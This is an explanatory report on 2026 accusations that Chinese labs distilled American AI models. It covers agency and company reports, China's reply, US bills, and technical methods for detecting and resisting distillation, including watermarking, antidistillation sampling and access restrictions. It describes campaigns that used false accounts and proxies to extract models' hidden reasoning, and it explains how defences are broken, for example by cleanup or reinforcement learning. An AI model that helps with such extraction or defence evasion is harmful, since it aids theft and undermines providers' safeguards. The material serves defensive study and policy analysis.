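| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The version of R1 that caused the alarm cannot have been trained on outputs from any of these models. Later versions might explain part of the list. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If the agencies meant the whole series, DeepSeek could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train V3.2. But neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5 was on sale in mid-2025, so either the list or the stated period must be wrong. Two other entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the names of OpenAI's products.

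The list for Moonshot has similar faults. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download, use and modify the model. Learning from it requires no false account, so its inclusion is not evidence of wrongdoing. The list also counts one Google image model twice, once under its product name and once under its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Anthropic, in its own account of Moonshot's conduct, also from September, names only Opus, a different line of Claude models.

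These mistakes suggest that the agencies assembled the lists carelessly, perhaps by merging several companies' reports, so it is unwise to rely on any single entry. They don't show that the main accusation is false. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

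### Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports of September 2026

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories. They included Xiaomi, SenseTime and four of the six laboratories that the agencies had already named or would soon name.

 MiniMax, the seventh, is on the agencies' list as well, which leaves StepFun as the only company that the agencies accused and Anthropic did not. For five of the laboratories, Anthropic gave a count:

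| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that the three-month counts cover all 92 days. They change the ranking, since DeepSeek's average over the days Anthropic counted was more than three times Moonshot's. DeepSeek's total for those two weeks was about 80 times what Anthropic had reported for it in February. Anthropic's figure for Alibaba had grown too. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Anthropic had earlier accused the company of 28.8 million interactions over six weeks.

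Anthropic also says that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into SFT data for three generations of its Qwen models. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges. If so, they deceived their customers and exposed private data, which is more serious than breaking a competitor's terms. The totals would then also include traffic that served customers, so they would overstate the amount of training data by an unknown margin.

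Anthropic says SenseTime, by contrast, bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude, so SenseTime may not have accepted any terms for those transcripts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic's conclusion that MiniMax wanted to harvest the exchanges is a reasonable inference from this, but still an inference. Shared proxies also complicate the counts, because Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts in a pool that it attributed to Alibaba.

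OpenAI was more cautious in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September. It reported an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. The number of prompts is very small compared with Anthropic's totals, but the s1 group had needed only 1,000 full traces.

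OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. It gave no technical grounds for the attribution, as Johnson points out, and declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic's report of similar behaviour on its own service also supports the charge against Moonshot, but the two companies share information about such campaigns, so their reports may not be fully independent.

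Some evidence comes from outside the American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found Chinese entities using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models. These public documents are good evidence that the practice is common, but weaker evidence of who used fraudulent accounts. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), an anonymous person familiar with Z.AI's plans said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model. If that is right, Z.AI had been counting on American models' outputs.

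### China's reply and the word "distillation"

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory on 9 September. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the agencies provided no evidence.

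The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard. It had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Some have. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, trained Inkling on text from Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits distillation. Learning from a model whose owner allows it is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names. The charge is stronger when applied to how American companies treat other people's work, because they trained their models on books and articles without asking most of the authors.

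In *The distillation panic*, Lambert argues that phrases such as "distillation attack" condemn a normal technique when the real complaint is about how some companies got access. The accusers accept part of this. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and reserves "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns without authorisation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the three agencies make a similar distinction and object to the coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and evasion of controls. In legislation, however, the wording could determine who breaks the law.

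### Bills and sanctions

The main bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April with John Moolenaar, a fellow Michigan Republican. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would require an assessment of foreign "model extraction attacks" on closed American models and create a public list of the attackers. It would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology.

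The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Lobby, a site that tracks legislation, records the vote as 43 to 0, with amendments, and lists passage by both chambers as pending. In July, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that supports legislation, was still asking Congress to revise the bill, objecting that it defines extraction too broadly and relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Lambert's concern applies here because a private company writes its own terms and can change them. A definition based on those terms could turn a customer's breach of contract into grounds for government sanctions.

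Other proposals are milder. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let AI companies share more information about distillation and other threats. It has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. In October, CyberScoop reported on another bipartisan bill, which concerns guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

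By mid-October 2026, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Commerce Department's new restriction of 19 November deals with chips. It requires licences to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American processors in data centres outside China, according to The Business Times.

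## Can a provider detect or prevent training on its outputs?

Anthropic based its accusations on account records that outsiders cannot check. But anyone can question a finished model, and people who suspect distillation often begin by asking the model who made it.

### What a model calls itself

Some models say they are ChatGPT or Claude even though another company made them. A model learns its name from training text, so if thousands of the teacher's answers contain "I'm ChatGPT", a student trained on them may give the same name. Developers can add examples with the right name, but these may not cover every language or way of asking.

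A model can also give the wrong name when its developer never sent OpenAI a request, because base models learn from ChatGPT conversations that people have posted online. Giving the right name does not rule out training on a rival's outputs either, because the developer may have deleted the teacher model's name from the data.

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried to turn such clues into scores. They looked for contradictions in what models said about their identity and measured how similar different models' answers were. Most well-known models scored high for distillation; the exceptions were Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. ByteDance had admitted to some early use of GPT output, which it says it later removed, so a low score does not prove that a developer never used a rival's text.

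Lee and colleagues also found that base models scored higher than models with further training. Developers normally use a teacher's answers in SFT, which base models have not yet had, so this result suggests that web text explains part of the scores. It does not rule out deliberate copying, because some developers also add model-written text to pre-training. The scores measure resemblance and cannot show where a developer got its data.

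### Watermarks that last through training

A provider can get better evidence by marking its text before anyone collects it. In one common watermarking scheme, the software uses the last few tokens and a secret key to pick a random-looking part of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before drawing the next token. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so readers are unlikely to notice a pattern. Anyone with the key can reconstruct each list and count the green tokens in a text.

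*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that students inherit some of this bias. If the green list after "the old" includes "house" but not "castle", the teacher writes "the old house" a little more often than it otherwise would, and SFT teaches the student the same preference. The bias is faint in ordinary output because it exists only after token sequences that occurred in the marked training text. The researchers therefore prompted the student with text like the teacher's and scored far more tokens than a normal watermark test needs.

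If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, a student that never saw marked text should choose green tokens about a quarter of the time. For N tokens, of which G are green, and a green share of γ, the test statistic is:

z = (G − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the green count under chance alone. If 2,650 of 10,000 tokens are green, the expected count by chance is 2,500 with a standard deviation of 43.3, so z is 150/43.3, or about 3.5. The p-value, the probability that a student without marked training data would score at least this high, is about 0.0003. A larger sample can reveal a much smaller bias. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens when they had the student's weights, and at that sample size a green share of 25.4% gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

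For the main experiment, a chat version of Llama 2 wrote about 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers. The researchers mixed marked and unmarked text in different proportions and fine-tuned the original LLaMA 7B on each mixture. The strength of the evidence depended on what the provider knew:

| Access to the student | Provider kept the text it sent the suspect | Provider has only similar text |
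|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data |
| Written answers only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data | p below 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked data |

The case of a provider facing thousands of false accounts usually belongs in the right-hand column, because the provider cannot tell which answers reached the suspect. But DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so a provider could use the more sensitive test on their models.

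The count must exclude repeated sequences and anything the student could have copied from the prompt, since the prompt itself contains marked text. Without these exclusions, the test on written answers gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for a student with no marked training data, so a provider that omitted them would almost certainly accuse an innocent developer.

Even a sound result shows only that the student trained on marked text. The developer could have bought that text from a reseller or found it on a public website. Later training also weakens the trace. In a student whose training data was 10% marked, a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text raised the typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

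*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make the watermark easier for a student to learn. An ordinary watermark raises the scores of all green tokens equally, including those that would almost never appear. This method uses a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, and concentrates on tokens that are already likely under the proxy. If the proxy gives token t probability q and all green tokens together probability L, the method changes the teacher's score for t in proportion to q(1 − L) if t is green and −qL if it is not.

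On school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. It also beat the ordinary watermark on dialogue and code, including when the student and proxy came from different model families. A p-value of 0.01 would be weak grounds for accusing a company, since the test could flag up to one in a hundred models that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs. But Xu and colleagues use a cautious formula, which would give the earlier example of 2,650 green tokens a p-value of 0.011, not 0.0003. A larger sample would strengthen the evidence.

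### Making reasoning traces harmful to students

A watermark does not stop anyone from training on the text. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such training by changing the probabilities used to sample each token from the teacher model. They aimed to make the teacher's reasoning traces bad training data while keeping them useful to customers.

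The provider again uses a proxy student, whose weights are θ. It chooses a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and measures the proxy's loss on it, ℓ(θ), which is higher when the proxy does worse. Suppose that the proxy now trains on one candidate token x. A training step of size η moves the weights in the direction that makes x more likely:

θ⁺ = θ + η∇log p(x; θ)

The harm from that token is the change in the loss:

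Δ(x) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(x) is positive, learning x makes the proxy worse at mathematics. Calculating this directly would take a separate training step and test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher wrote a token. For a small step, however, the harm is approximately an inner product of two gradients:

Δ(x) ≈ η⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇log p(x; θ)⟩

An inner product is the same in either order, and the shortcut depends on this. The effect of learning x on the loss is proportional to the effect of raising the loss on the probability of x. The provider therefore calculates g = ∇ℓ(θ) once and makes a second copy of the proxy, with its weights moved a small distance ε along g. This copy is slightly worse at mathematics. Comparing the two copies gives an estimate of the harm, rescaled to drop η, for every token at once:

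Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

A token has a high harm score if the worse copy considers it more likely than the original does. The software then draws the teacher's next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ̂(x))

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. For example, suppose that the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the temperature is 1 and λΔ̂ is 0 for the first token and 0.5 for the second. The second token's weight rises from 0.4 to 0.66, so the teacher now chooses it 52% of the time. With the same harm score, a token that started at 0.001 would remain rare, so the defence mostly chooses among words the teacher might have written anyway. A larger λ does more damage to the student but also makes the teacher less accurate.

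Savani and colleagues tested this with a seven-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. Training on the teacher's traces left the student worse than before distillation, while the teacher still answered 70% of problems correctly. Raising the sampling temperature had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

The defence still makes the teacher's outputs worse for customers. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that it lowers the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that some defended traces changed language partway through or contained meaningless fragments, even when the final answer was right. The provider also has to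 run both copies of the proxy for every token.

### Do these defences hold up?

The original experiment assumed an imitator who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers. When Libon and colleagues let the imitator clean up the text before training, the student model's accuracy rose well above the published result. They argue that a claim about a defence means little unless it specifies how many requests the imitator can make, how many questions it has, and what the API allows.

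Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared simpler defences, which alter an answer after the teacher has written it. The nine configurations were paraphrasing at three strengths, replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of answers with wrong ones, limiting answers to 512 or 1,024 tokens, and removing the reasoning. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts, and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each altered set. These are the results without a defence and with the strongest version of each kind:

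| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, coding | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that lowered the student's scores much, and it did so only in mathematics. The coding test has 164 problems, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Jiang's comparison also leaves out the student's scores before distillation. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already a capable model and might not have gained much from the teacher even without the defences.

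The teacher's fall to 12.6% accuracy is odd, because the defence Jiang describes removes the steps only after the teacher has solved the problem, which should leave the final answer unchanged. The removal may have damaged many answers. If so, the student did badly partly because it trained on faulty ones. Commercial models that hide their reasoning still reason before they answer, so their customers should not expect a similar loss of accuracy.

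More seriously, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning (RL) can undo most of the harm a defence does to a student model. Researchers had tested defences immediately after distillation, but a competing laboratory would normally continue with RL. They trained a small Qwen student on traces from a teacher that used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, then gave the student RL on mathematics problems. The low and middle strengths reduced the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%. Both harmed the student at first, but after RL it did almost as well as a student trained on undefended traces, and better than one that had RL without any distillation. At the highest strength the harm lasted, but the teacher lost 86% of its performance.

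RL can undo the damage because it needs only occasional success. A student that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer in 32 tries, and RL can then reinforce that answer. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation is particularly good at increasing the number of problems a student can solve when given many attempts, and spoiled traces apparently retain much of this benefit. They used very small models, so the result may not fully apply to leading laboratories. They reach a similar conclusion about the reasoning summaries that commercial services show. In OpenAI's comparison, however, training on full traces still had an advantage after a small amount of RL, at least with the largest reasoning allowance.

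*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to avoid any harm to ordinary customers. It leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and controls the random numbers used to sample from them. Within one account, answers vary as usual. When different accounts send similar requests, the software reuses the same random numbers, so an imitator with many accounts collects less varied data. In the simplest version, which has no prompts, 50 accounts yield no more distinct samples than one. The method is meant for imitators who concentrate on one skill, and the researchers report that it weakened student models in mathematics and coding.

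### Restricting access

The companies mainly control who can use their models and what those users can see. Since releasing o1 in 2024, OpenAI has shown summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full traces. Anthropic also summarises reasoning, and many providers have restricted access to token probabilities. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, revealed a more deceptive measure, in which the API silently added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions.

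SecurityBrief UK reports that by February 2026 Anthropic had built classifiers to detect distillation in its traffic, including coordinated activity across many accounts. Anthropic had also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent customers often used these routes to gain access.

In October, Anthropic reported "early evidence" that newer measures had left distillers with around 90 to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the company's equivalent figure, 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. According to 许, Anthropic restricted changes to conversation histories for new API accounts and limited which models and organisations can read a trace. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic lowers the usage limits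 of accounts that keep trying. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

OpenAI reported in November that its own testers' success rate at extracting hidden reasoning had fallen from 54.0% to 0.2%. The test covered only methods that OpenAI already knew, and outsiders may find others. Anthropic's figure comes from real traffic, but the company can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have become better at hiding.

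Neither figure measures rivals' progress. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. As a rough guide, a 99% cut would still leave about 1.5 million, more than the million or so prompts that Lambert considers typical for seeding reasoning. A lab could also switch to teacher models with public weights.

Safeguards against distillation also affect honest customers. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. Since 24 September 2026, it has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with error rates this low. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that a customer can therefore pay and receive no answer. Some developers have had to update their software to work with the new restrictions. Customers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning also find it harder to locate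 the step where it went wrong.

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. According to 许, the company wants other providers to adopt similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model.
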